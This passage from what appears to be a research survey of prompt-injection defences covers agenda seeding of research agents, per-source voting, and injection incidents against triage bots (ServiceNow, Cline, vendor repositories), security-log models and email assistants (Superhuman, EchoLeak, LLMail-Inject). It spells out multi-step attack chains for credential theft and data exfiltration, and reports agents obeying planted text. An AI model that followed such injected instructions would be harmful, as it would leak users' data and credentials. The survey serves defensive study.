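| Tell the agent to cross-check and distrust isolated claims | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Mark evidence that traces back to a single website | 15.0% | 100% |

The attack contained no instructions for the filter to detect. Telling the agent to be suspicious worked best against the attack, but partly by making the agent reluctant to conclude anything. Under attack, the share of runs that ended with the best product fell from 73.1% to 66.2%, and in 22.5% of runs the agent named no top pick.

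The experiment shows that an agent can resist advertising and crude injections and still adopt a stranger's idea of what to measure. However, it used an artificial web and one agent instead of an orchestrator and workers, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. The planted instruction was a single sentence, so the results don't show that agenda seeding works better than a carefully written injection.

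Planted pages can also influence a whole report. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, wrote sets of five documents, each arguing one step of a false or slanted story and citing the conclusions of the others. They added these to real search results for gpt-researcher, an open-source system running on older OpenAI models, and let them compete for a place among the sources. For each of 25 questions, an AI model extracted 30 claims from the report and judged whether each matched a claim in the planted documents. The score is

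*S* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *mᵢ* is 1 if claim *i* matches and 0 if not, and the weight *wᵢ* runs from 4 for a plain factual claim to 8 for one that frames the whole topic. With all five documents in play, the average score was 26.4%. It was highest for forecasts of trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%). Some matches may be innocent, because each planted document starts from an uncontroversial premise that an honest report might also contain.

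The system in this experiment turns its early findings into new subtasks, as Anthropic's orchestrator does. The overall score did not rise steadily with more rounds of research, but the planted story changed form. It appeared as an openly slanted description of the topic in shallow research and as apparent fact in deeper research, which a reader would find harder to notice.

Pan and colleagues reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions by reminding the planner of the original question whenever it created follow-up tasks. Luo and colleagues adapted this idea for one of their defences, which discarded follow-up searches whose wording was too far from the question. It removed 39% of the searches for invented measurements and 9% of normal ones, but the attacker's product came first as often as without the defence. In many runs, the first, general searches had already found the attacker's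 test results.

### One source, one vote

Reading the sources separately is a partial remedy. Anthropic's workers have separate contexts, so a page that one worker reads cannot directly affect another's searches. But each worker reads many pages together, and the orchestrator reads all the findings together. At either point, a planted page containing the claim that the other sources are out of date could change how the model interprets them.

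The map-reduce pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues adapt from distributed computing, closes both gaps. In the "map" step, a separate quarantined model reads each document. In the "reduce" step, either ordinary software combines the answers, or a language model does so after receiving them through a typed channel. Their example is an assistant that looks for this month's invoices in a folder. Each file gets its own model, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer for any other file.

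In 2024 Xiang and colleagues introduced RobustRAG, which applies this idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. According to Luo and colleagues, RobustRAG produces an answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers to limit the influence of any one of them. The method is provably robust if the number of malicious passages stays below a known bound.

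A plain majority vote shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose the orchestrator wants to know whether a provider freezes payouts after a sudden rise in sales, and the search returns ten pages. The provider planted two of them, and both support the answer no. Of the eight honest pages, six support yes and two support no. A quarantined model reads each page separately and returns one word, and the controller counts six votes for yes and four for no. The result is yes, as it would have been without the planted pages. If the honest pages had split five to three in favor of yes, the planted pages would have caused a tie.

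The controller doesn't know which pages are planted, so it has to assume a limit. Call this limit *k*, and let *a* be the votes for the winning answer and *b* the votes for the runner-up. In the worst case, all *k* planted pages voted for the winner. The honest pages certainly favoured the winner if

*a* − *k* > *b*.

With *k* = 2, a count of seven to three passes, because at least five honest pages voted for the winner and at most three voted against it. The actual count of six to four fails even though the winning answer is correct, because the controller can't rule out that the honest pages split four to four.

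The vote works the same way whether a planted page contains an instruction or a false claim. An injection might take over the model that reads its page, but that model can only return one wrong word. Isolation is therefore more useful for research than a check on actions, which would let the false claim through.

### Where voting fails

The guarantee fails if an attacker exceeds the assumed limit on malicious pages, which can happen. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the attacker controlled three of the four pages each search returned, enough to win any vote among them. Planted pages can also push honest ones out of the results before the vote. Even when the guarantee holds, the result only reflects what most of the honest pages state, and those pages may all be wrong or have copied the same press release.

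Voting also needs answers that software can compare. Software can count yes and no, or the names of providers, but ten web pages of advice on choosing a provider won't share a paragraph. A model could merge ten separate summaries into a report, but it would then read untrusted prose from all ten sources together, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The system could instead put each claim in the report to a vote, but the orchestrator can't choose those claims well without reading the untrusted text.

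A vote also discards rare findings. If only two of the ten pages mention frozen payouts, the other eight neither support nor contradict the claim. A controller that allows for up to two planted pages can't accept it, since both of those pages might be planted. It would reject the invented stability index for the same reason, because only the attacker's pages report it. A simple majority among the pages that address the question, with no allowance for planted ones, would accept both claims.

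Several rounds of research make this worse, because the guarantees of RobustRAG and similar methods cover only a single round of retrieval. In agenda seeding, the attacker's first page influences which question the agent asks next. It could lead the agent to ask the wrong question, such as which power station has the best stability index. A vote on the answer could then be unanimous because only the attacker's pages contain one.

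Luo and colleagues list three later methods, all from 2025. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages and filters out suspicious clusters, InstructRAG has the model write out its reasons for relying on a passage, and Astute RAG reconciles the passages with what the model learned in training. They say all three still assume that most of the retrieved material is honest. Attackers can exploit that assumption with pages that confirm one another. Bi and colleagues tested ten search agents and found that such pages made the agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence. When prompted to verify more, the agents did more checking but rarely corrected a claim they had already accepted.

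The last defence in the table, which Luo and colleagues call provenance tagging, tries to deal with several rounds of searching directly. The software checks whether a follow-up search uses a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far. If so, it marks the pages the search finds, and the agent may not let a criterion that rests only on marked pages decide its conclusion. Pages found by searching for a term will naturally mention it, so they don't independently confirm that it matters.

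Unlike a vote, this method keeps rare findings. The agent can still report that one forum complains of frozen payouts, as long as it doesn't choose a provider on that basis alone. However, the method reduced the attacker's success rate only from 20% to 15%, and the attacker can get around it by having two websites mention the invented measurement instead of one. When Luo and colleagues tried this, the attacker's product came first in 17.5% of runs with the defence and 18.8% without it.

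## Triage of support tickets and repository issues

Triage means sorting incoming requests so that the right people deal with them in the right order. Support desks triage customers' messages, and software projects triage issues, the bug reports and requests that users post. The result is usually a category, a priority and a queue, all chosen from short lists, so triage seems ideal for a typed channel. A quarantined model reads the ticket and returns those three values, and none of the sender's text reaches the orchestrator.

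Suppose a customer tells the online shop that her new lamp works well, although the plug gets hot after an hour and has left a brown mark on the socket. The orchestrator might receive only the fields category = product fault, urgency = medium, and order number = 48377. Each of these is defensible, but the orchestrator can't tell from them that the shop may be selling a fire hazard. The designer was thinking of scratched shades and missing screws, so had no reason to add a field for scorch marks.

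Even if the model had returned urgency = high, the orchestrator wouldn't have the reason. It could be a burning smell, a threat to sue or a rent payment due on Friday, and the shop should respond to each differently. Whoever acts next also needs details that don't fit in a category, such as whether the customer is still using the lamp. For a bug report, these details are the software version, the error message and the steps to reproduce the fault. An agent that goes on to fix the bug needs even more detail.

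After triage, a person who acts on a ticket can open the original, but if an agent does this job, it must read the ticket too, so a stranger's text reaches an agent with the power to act. In several deployed systems, the triage agent itself had that power from the start or could get it.

### A ticket that enlisted a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage IT requests, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of cloud software research at the security company AppOmni, found that text in a ticket could make one of these agents recruit a more powerful one. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack.

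ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can help each other even if no developer has linked them in a workflow. ServiceNow divides the orchestrator's work between two components. One manages the task and delegates parts of it, and the other, which ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator, looks for an agent suited to each part. By default, agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel join the same team, and the Orchestrator can find all of them.

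Costello's attack used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises tickets to categorise them, and the other can read, create and update records.

1. Costello created an account that could open tickets but not read other people's. From this account, he opened a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a second, restricted ticket into this one before continuing with its task. The description added that the agent could find other agents to help.
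2. An administrator set the categorising agent to work on the ticket.
3. The categorising agent treated the description as part of its job and enlisted the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent read the restricted ticket and copied its text into Costello's ticket, where the low-level account could see it.

The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the user who starts them, in this case the administrator, not the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider. These were all a researcher's tests, and AppOmni gives no success rate.

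ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". He advises customers to require a person's approval before any tool changes a record or sends an email, and to put agents that only read tickets on a separate team from agents that can change them.

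A typed channel would also have stopped this attack, because a categorising agent that could return only a category could not have asked for help. The rule that David C relayed, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it processes, would have stopped it by preventing the agents from opening the restricted ticket. But an agent limited to one customer's tickets can't notice that ten other people have reported the same fault, and noticing this is a large part of good triage.

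### The Cline triage bot

Somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a triage bot to their GitHub repository. The bot ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a ready-made component called Claude Code Action. Anybody with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The bot could run shell commands, and the software pasted each issue's title straight into its prompt.

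Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an outsider could get from an issue title to Cline's releases.

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and claims that the bot must install a certain package before it can continue.
2. The bot installs the package, which automatically runs a program of the attacker's. The model has no opportunity to inspect the program first.
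3. The program tampers with the repository's cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs don't have to download them again. It fills the cache with junk until GitHub discards the genuine files, then puts altered ones in their place.
4. Overnight, a separate job that publishes test versions of Cline loads the altered files. The attacker's program now runs inside a job that holds the credentials for publishing Cline, and it copies them.

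Khan tried the first two steps in a copy of the repository. Claude ran his program in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made. The title describes an obstacle and a way around it, as did the fake permission error that hijacked orchestrators in laboratory tests.

Cline had let the bot read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. Cline also told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. Neither precaution blocked this route, because the triage bot and the nightly job shared a cache, and the credentials for test versions also worked for production releases.

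Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that the company removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person told Khan by email that they held working credentials. Khan forwarded this to Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

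On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish a version of the command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on users' computers. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Cline found no other change to the package, and Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low. The attacker could have used the same credential to publish something much more harmful.

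The thief probably came in through the triage bot. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the bot the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before he published his report and used it against the bot. Rizwan explains the bot's weakness but does not trace the theft.

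Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and has replaced its long-lived npm credentials with proof that each release came from a particular job. Rizwan writes that any future automation will be read-only, without shell access.

Cline's bot didn't need most of the capabilities that Cline gave up to sort issues. A bot can label an issue, search the code for the relevant file and post a reply without running any commands. However, the surest way to tell a real bug from a user's mistake is to follow the steps in the report. Those steps are instructions from a stranger, and some will be shell commands. A bot that follows them needs a disposable machine that holds no credentials and shares no files with anything important. Cline's bot ran on a temporary machine, but the cache remained after the machine was gone.

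### Flaws in the AI vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged (2026) of Novee, a company that sells AI-based security testing, tested the bots that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own public repositories. In each case, an outsider's issue could reach a bot with access to credentials. Cline's developers had chosen risky settings, but these bots used the settings that the three companies supply by default. Novee announced the findings in July 2026, and Meged demonstrated them at the Black Hat security conference in August.

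| Bot | What an outsider could achieve | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | run code and steal credentials; after fixes, steal credentials by two other routes | several patches, a reward for each round of findings and a public vulnerability entry |
| Google's Gemini CLI | get past a restriction on commands and read credentials held by another process | a new set of rules for what the program trusts when no person is present |
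| OpenAI's Codex | leave instructions that a later, more privileged run would obey | separate jobs for the two runs, and a warning in the documentation |

Anthropic's software put each shell command through 23 security checks. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged found a command that passed the checks as harmless text but ran a program of his choice. After Anthropic removed general access to shell commands, he stole secrets using commands that the software approved automatically because they only read files. After another fix, he had the bot visit public pages on an approved website and recovered the secrets from the pages' download counters. Microsoft had also found a way for this bot to leak credentials while reading issue text, and described it in June (Microsoft, 2026).

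The Codex case matters most for typed channels because it shows that a typed channel protects an orchestrator only if it is the sole connection to the agent that reads the untrusted text. OpenAI's bot looked for duplicate issues in two runs that shared a folder. An attacker's issue could make the first run write to AGENTS.md, which the second run loaded as trusted instructions. Even if the first run could pass on only a yes or a no, the attacker's sentences would still have reached the second run through the folder.

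In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". He locates the flaws in the surrounding software, where one component declares something safe and a later one relies on that with more power than the first check accounted for. For example, a command that only reads files is no longer harmless if the next component publishes its output. He recommends checking again at the point of use.

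Underhill (2026) explains in *Black Hat 2026* that, for Codex, OpenAI hardened its own repository, but other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. Witts's report that the vendors have patched all of these vulnerabilities is therefore too strong for Codex. Novee estimates that more than 100 public repositories have similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

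### Labels and summaries of the same security logs

All of these attacks gave an outsider power that the triage agent shouldn't have had. Even if a designer removes that power, so that the agent has no tools and can only describe what it reads, an attacker can still try to change the description.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang tested this in May 2026 with a model that helps security staff sort through network activity logs. Some of the text in these logs comes from intruders. A web server, for instance, logs the address each visitor requests, so someone trying to break in can include an instruction to the model in the same request. The model then receives the instruction as part of the evidence of the intrusion.

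The researchers generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as attempts to run database commands. They planted text in each of those 120 and gave the entries to GPT-4o-mini, which labelled each entry, summarised it and recommended a response. They tested four kinds of planted text and four defences across these three tasks, for a total of 48 combinations.

For labels, the planted text succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. For summaries, it succeeded if the model accepted the instruction, left out the intrusion or gave a benign verdict that the entry contradicted. The two most effective kinds of planted text were a forged ending, which imitates the end of the log and adds a benign verdict, and a forged authority, which is written as if it came from the organisation's own security staff. The table gives their success rates.

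| Defence | Forged ending, labels | Forged ending, summaries | Forged authority, labels | Forged authority, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("naive") | 17% | 96% | 68% | 49% |
| Mark the log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 15% | 44% |
| Mark the fields and remove suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 22% | 35% |
| Mark the fields and restrict the output to fixed choices | 16% | 38% | 33% | 24% |

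The margin of error is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, and text disguised as encoded data had no effect on any task. The second result suggests that the model rarely missed an intrusion unless the planted text misled it.

With no defence, the forged ending influenced 96% of summaries, but none contained an explicit "benign" label. The model typically left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

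Under constrained output, the model had to choose from a few prepared summaries instead of writing its own. The forged ending still succeeded 38% of the time. The restriction applies to the model's output, which it produces after reading the planted text. If that text leads the model to classify the entry as harmless, the model picks the harmless summary, and the controller accepts it because it is on the list.

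Limiting the field to a single bit doesn't help here either, because whether to investigate an intrusion is a yes-or-no decision, and an attacker can change it by getting the worker to report "benign".

Restricting the output even seems to have made one attack more effective. With the log fields marked as untrusted, the forged authority changed 15% of labels without the restriction and 33% with it. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has few options, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to choose "benign" more often, but they did not test this explanation separately.

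Under the forged ending, constrained summaries failed more than twice as often as constrained labels, which is also odd because both are choices from a short list. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted a summary as a failure even if it merely played down the intrusion. Asking for a label may also focus the model on whether the entry is malicious, while asking for a summary leaves open what matters. If so, a designer should ask the quarantined model narrow questions even when the answers come from a fixed list.

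Removing suspicious phrases worked better than constrained output against the forged ending, which then succeeded 27% of the time, but worse against forged authority in summaries. This defence probably also depends on the attacker using phrases that the filter's author expected. Across all tasks and texts, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with constrained output, the lowest of the four.

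These figures come from one small model, released in 2024, reading artificial logs with a fixed set of planted texts, and such rates can go out of date quickly. The researchers also built a simple simulation based on earlier studies. It predicted that plain orders to ignore instructions would succeed 92% of the time in labelling, a task in which the real model never obeyed them. The reason constrained output failed is less likely to go out of date, because any model has to read the text before it can choose a label.

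### Routing by label

A common compromise is to have the model choose a label and ordinary software route the ticket by that label, while a person or a low-privilege agent reads the ticket's text. At the online shop, the controller would send everything labelled "duplicate charge" to billing, where a clerk would open the message. An attacker could then do little more than get a message into the wrong queue or to the front of one.

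Sending a message to the wrong queue usually does little harm, because the clerk who opens it can pass it on. The mistake is more serious when nobody reads the queue, as with tickets marked as spam or alerts marked benign. Those labels are decisions to do nothing, so they need more support than a model's choice. Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise inaction only when software can check the evidence for it. A security team could also let the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it below the level set by a conventional detector.

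At a support desk, by contrast, customers gain by seeming urgent. The shop could calculate part of the urgency from its own records, such as the size of the payment or the number of days a parcel is overdue. But it has no record of a hot plug, so it has to rely on what the customer says.

Routing tickets by label leaves most of the work to the clerk, even when every label is right. A clerk can sort the double charge into the billing queue in a few seconds, but then has to decide what to do about the pending payment and write to the customer. Automating only the sorting may be a reasonable choice, but it is much less than the manager probably hoped for from an AI system.

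Giving the prose to a low-privilege agent instead doesn't remove this problem. The agent can work out that the shop should wait for the pending charge, but it can't act on that conclusion. It has to report to the orchestrator, again through typed fields or an untrusted summary, so the orchestrator still has to make the decision that needed the prose.

The agent's low privileges also have to limit what it can do indirectly. Cline's bot had few permissions of its own, and ServiceNow's categorising agent needed help to change a record. Meged advises teams to trace every path by which an agent's output, or anything else it can influence, reaches a later stage with different privileges. For a triage agent, this means checking which other agents it can call, which files it can write and whose account it runs under.

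The reason for an escalation is easier to preserve. The quarantined model could choose a reason from a list, such as danger, legal threat or deadline, and return the number of the sentence that supports it. The controller would then highlight that sentence in the customer's message, so the clerk could spot a wrong choice more easily. The orchestrator would still receive only a reason code and a sentence number. Pandey and Bhujang similarly suggest that a model reading logs should cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict.

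The unusual ticket is harder to triage. If the model labels the hot plug "none of these", a person reads it and probably sees the danger. If it chooses "product fault", which is also correct, the ticket waits in the same queue as the scratched shades. If three customers report hot plugs in the same week and three different clerks answer them, each clerk may assume that a single lamp is faulty and send an identical one with the same plug. All the tickets reach the orchestrator, but these three arrive only as product faults, in a week that may have had forty.

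## Drafting email replies

An assistant often has to look something up in its user's other mail to answer an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse an assistant that is asked to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, based on the user's recent messages.

Suppose the company that makes the online shop's lamps writes to the shop's manager to ask how many lamps the shop expects to order for spring and when the warehouse can accept a delivery. The manager's mailbox contains both answers, along with a cheaper quotation from a rival lamp maker and a letter from the bank about the shop's overdraft. A good reply gives the two answers without hinting at the quotation or the overdraft.

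An attacker doesn't need access to the shop's systems, because anyone can send the manager an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker might want to get confidential information, send messages in the manager's name, or hide mail from the manager by deleting or moving it.

### A safe sequence of actions and an unsafe reply

Under a fixed plan, the orchestrator reads the manager's request and commits to its actions before it reads any mail.

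1. Open the lamp maker's email.
2. Work out what the email asks for and write search terms.
3. Search the manager's recent mail.
4. Write a reply from the results.
5. Send the reply to the lamp maker.

The lamp maker's email cannot add a step or a recipient, which rules out some serious failures. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal test in which a user asked the Atlas browser's agent to draft an out-of-office reply. A planted email in the inbox told the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. The agent sent the letter and never wrote the reply. A plan with no message to the chief executive would have prevented this.

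The lamp maker's email still determines the search terms in step 2 and influences the wording in step 4. If the email contains an instruction to include any other lamp quotations, the assistant may carry out the five steps exactly as planned and send the rival's price to the lamp maker.

The dual LLM pattern has the same weakness. A quarantined model turns the lamp maker's email into search terms, then writes a reply from the email and the search results. The orchestrator handles all this text as opaque variables and has the controller send the reply unread. The quarantined model can leak the quotation without any tools, because the controller sends whatever the model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a manipulated reply could also carry instructions, or a further prompt injection, to the user's coworkers.

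They expect neither design to make an email assistant much less useful, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what the mail says. This request, for example, always calls for the same five steps, so the orchestrator can choose every action without reading the text. Only the content of the reply depends on the outsider's message, but the reply can still leak information.

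Email replies are hard to secure because a reply has to combine an outsider's request with private data and then leave the organisation. Summarising the lamp maker's email for the manager, or searching the mailbox and showing the results only to the manager, discloses nothing to the lamp maker. A rule that private data may never leave under the influence of outside text would block the leak, but also the correct reply. Typed fields can carry a number or a date, which is enough for an agent that negotiates meeting times by email, but a designer can't define fields in advance for everything that correspondents might ask.

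The lamp maker could even ask openly what other suppliers charge. If the assistant has been told to provide whatever the sender wants, it would be following its user's instructions by answering. The manager presumably meant only information suitable for a supplier, but never said so, and the instruction lets the sender choose what the assistant discloses.

### Superhuman's leaking summaries

Private mail can also leak without the assistant sending any email. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (12 January 2026) documents this in Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. PromptArmor sells security monitoring of AI products.

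The researchers placed a hostile email in a test user's inbox, and the user did not open it. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant retrieved that email along with confidential ones. According to the hostile email, the user had to be offered a form for giving feedback on the search results. The email got the assistant to add to its answer an image whose web address contained the text of the other emails. The user's browser automatically requested that address to display the image, and the request submitted the emails to a Google Form that the attacker controlled.

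Superhuman had restricted the websites its pages could load content from, but it allowed the Google address that also hosts forms. Willison (2026) identifies this as the root cause. One answer could leak the full text of several sensitive emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40. PromptArmor had hidden its instructions as white text on a white background, but it didn't need to, because the user never had to open the email.

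PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday, then made further fixes until 11 January. These were all PromptArmor's own tests, and its account mentions no real victims.

Other companies have had similar problems. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how one email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an automatically loaded image and an approved Microsoft web address. Microsoft fixed this and knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In April 2026, PromptArmor reported to OpenAI that a request to triage email could make Codex leak messages to a Google Form. PromptArmor's *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data* states that OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

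The Superhuman leak happened when the browser displayed the summary, so restricting the assistant to a fixed plan of reading the mail and writing a summary would not have stopped it. Refusing to load images from addresses written by a model would have stopped this version with very little inconvenience to users. But PromptArmor found that data could also leak because Superhuman's assistant could open any web address while searching for information. An email assistant therefore needs limits on everything that can make a network request, including the screen that displays its answers.

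### The LLMail-Inject challenge

From December 2024 to April 2025, Microsoft and several universities let the public attack a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 attempts by 839 participants, with 208,095 distinct attack texts.

Each participant wrote an email for the simulated user's mailbox. The user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of the ten latest emails or a question about a project. An attack succeeded if the software retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. On the last of the four levels, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which parts of each attempt had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

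The first phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3. Fewer than 1% of its 370,724 submissions succeeded, but failed attempts carried no penalty, so persistent teams did much better than one would expect from that rate. The table shows how the defences performed on the level with the profit forecast, with success rates for GPT-4o-mini.

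| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise injections | 60.0% | 55 |
| Marking the emails as data ("spotlighting") | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it has left its task | 44.0% | 165 |
| A second language model as judge | 31.8% | 535 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | – |

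The number of attempts varied widely between teams. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on the first-phase emails that had made the assistant call its email tool, the judge detected 99.4% of them. A third of the teams can still beat a defence that detects nearly every attack if each team can try hundreds of times. A real attacker would struggle to send one person 535 suspicious emails, but could practise on a copy of the same product.

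For the second phase, from 13 March to 17 April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No submission in this phase beat all the defences together on GPT-4o-mini. The phase used only the first two levels and changed several defences at once, so it doesn't show which change helped.

Newer models resisted the collected attacks better but not completely. In replays, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 did not revise any attack after it failed.

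These rates all concern an action the user never requested. The simulated user wanted only summaries and answers, so a fixed plan without the email tool would have stopped every attack in the challenge. That remedy won't work for the manager's request, because sending an email is part of the job.

It also makes the attacks harder to recognise. Many successful submissions looked like ordinary office mail, and one was a friendly reminder to send a confirmation, with a promise of pizza and beer. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors should consider whether an instruction is addressed to the user or the assistant, whether it fits the current task, and whether the user asked for the resulting action. A supplier's open question about rival prices would pass all three checks, because it is addressed to the manager, fits the task of answering the email, and leads only to the reply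 that the manager requested.

### What the reader of a draft can catch

The obvious safeguard is for the manager to read each reply before it goes out. A careful reader can catch a wrong recipient, a rival's price or a strange request to a colleague. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a sufficiently vigilant user would prevent many attacks this way. They consider the burden fairly low on a desktop computer, where the user expects the draft anyway, but much higher with a voice assistant.

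Messages to someone in the same organisation also need review, even though no data leaves. An attacker might want the assistant to ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and the coworker would be more likely to comply because the message really comes from the manager's account.

A draft can also contain things its reader can't see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant could encode private data in characters that don't appear on screen. In *Stealing emails via prompt injections*, Heinzelmann and Port (2025) found that an AI email client would process instructions an attacker had hidden in the formatting of an incoming email. These problems are easier to fix because software can remove invisible characters from a draft and display the full address behind each link.

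False or unsuitable content in plain view is harder to deal with. If the draft gives the wrong delivery date, the manager has to remember the right one or look it up, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Content can also be true and look harmless but come from a confidential source. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the underlying invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

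Approval also has to come before any data leaves. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a brief summary of another PromptArmor investigation, describes an assistant that edited a page to include an image from an attacker's website. The software asked whether the user trusted the website, but the browser had already requested the image and leaked the data, so rejecting the edit made no difference.

### Approval without scrutiny

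People often approve unsafe requests even when evidence of the danger is on the screen. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Each person used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
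|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including recipient and file | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information, although they took about twice as long. The advantage of organising the facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers faced an unsafe request half the time. Such requests are rare in ordinary use, so people are probably less alert to them.

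The organised interface relies on software that records which sources went into each file. An email assistant could list the messages behind a draft, and a manager who saw the rival's quotation on that list would know to look more closely. But the software in this study records everything the agent read, because it can't tell which parts shaped the result. If the search returned 30 messages, the manager would get a list of 30 possible sources for a two-sentence reply.

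The largest figures on approval come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

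Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated check would replace most approval requests, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also knew that nothing of their own was at risk. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many harmless requests.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but it may be less useful for the manager's request. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the outside text the agent has read, which keeps an injection from influencing it directly. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. If a manager asks the assistant to send a supplier whatever the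 supplier wants, the model could easily read that as consent to more than the manager intended.

People also fail to notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with compromised agents, including one that managed email, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and the user could check the problem quickly.

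*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft in 58% of the messages and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

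People may review a complete reply more carefully than a tool call. A clinician knows the patient and signs the message, while a developer may see a command as an interruption. The type of request seems to matter in programming too, where Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. However, the clinicians' heavy editing may just reflect poor drafts, in which case better drafts would get less scrutiny. These studies also measured only how much clinicians edited and didn't test whether they would find a planted falsehood.

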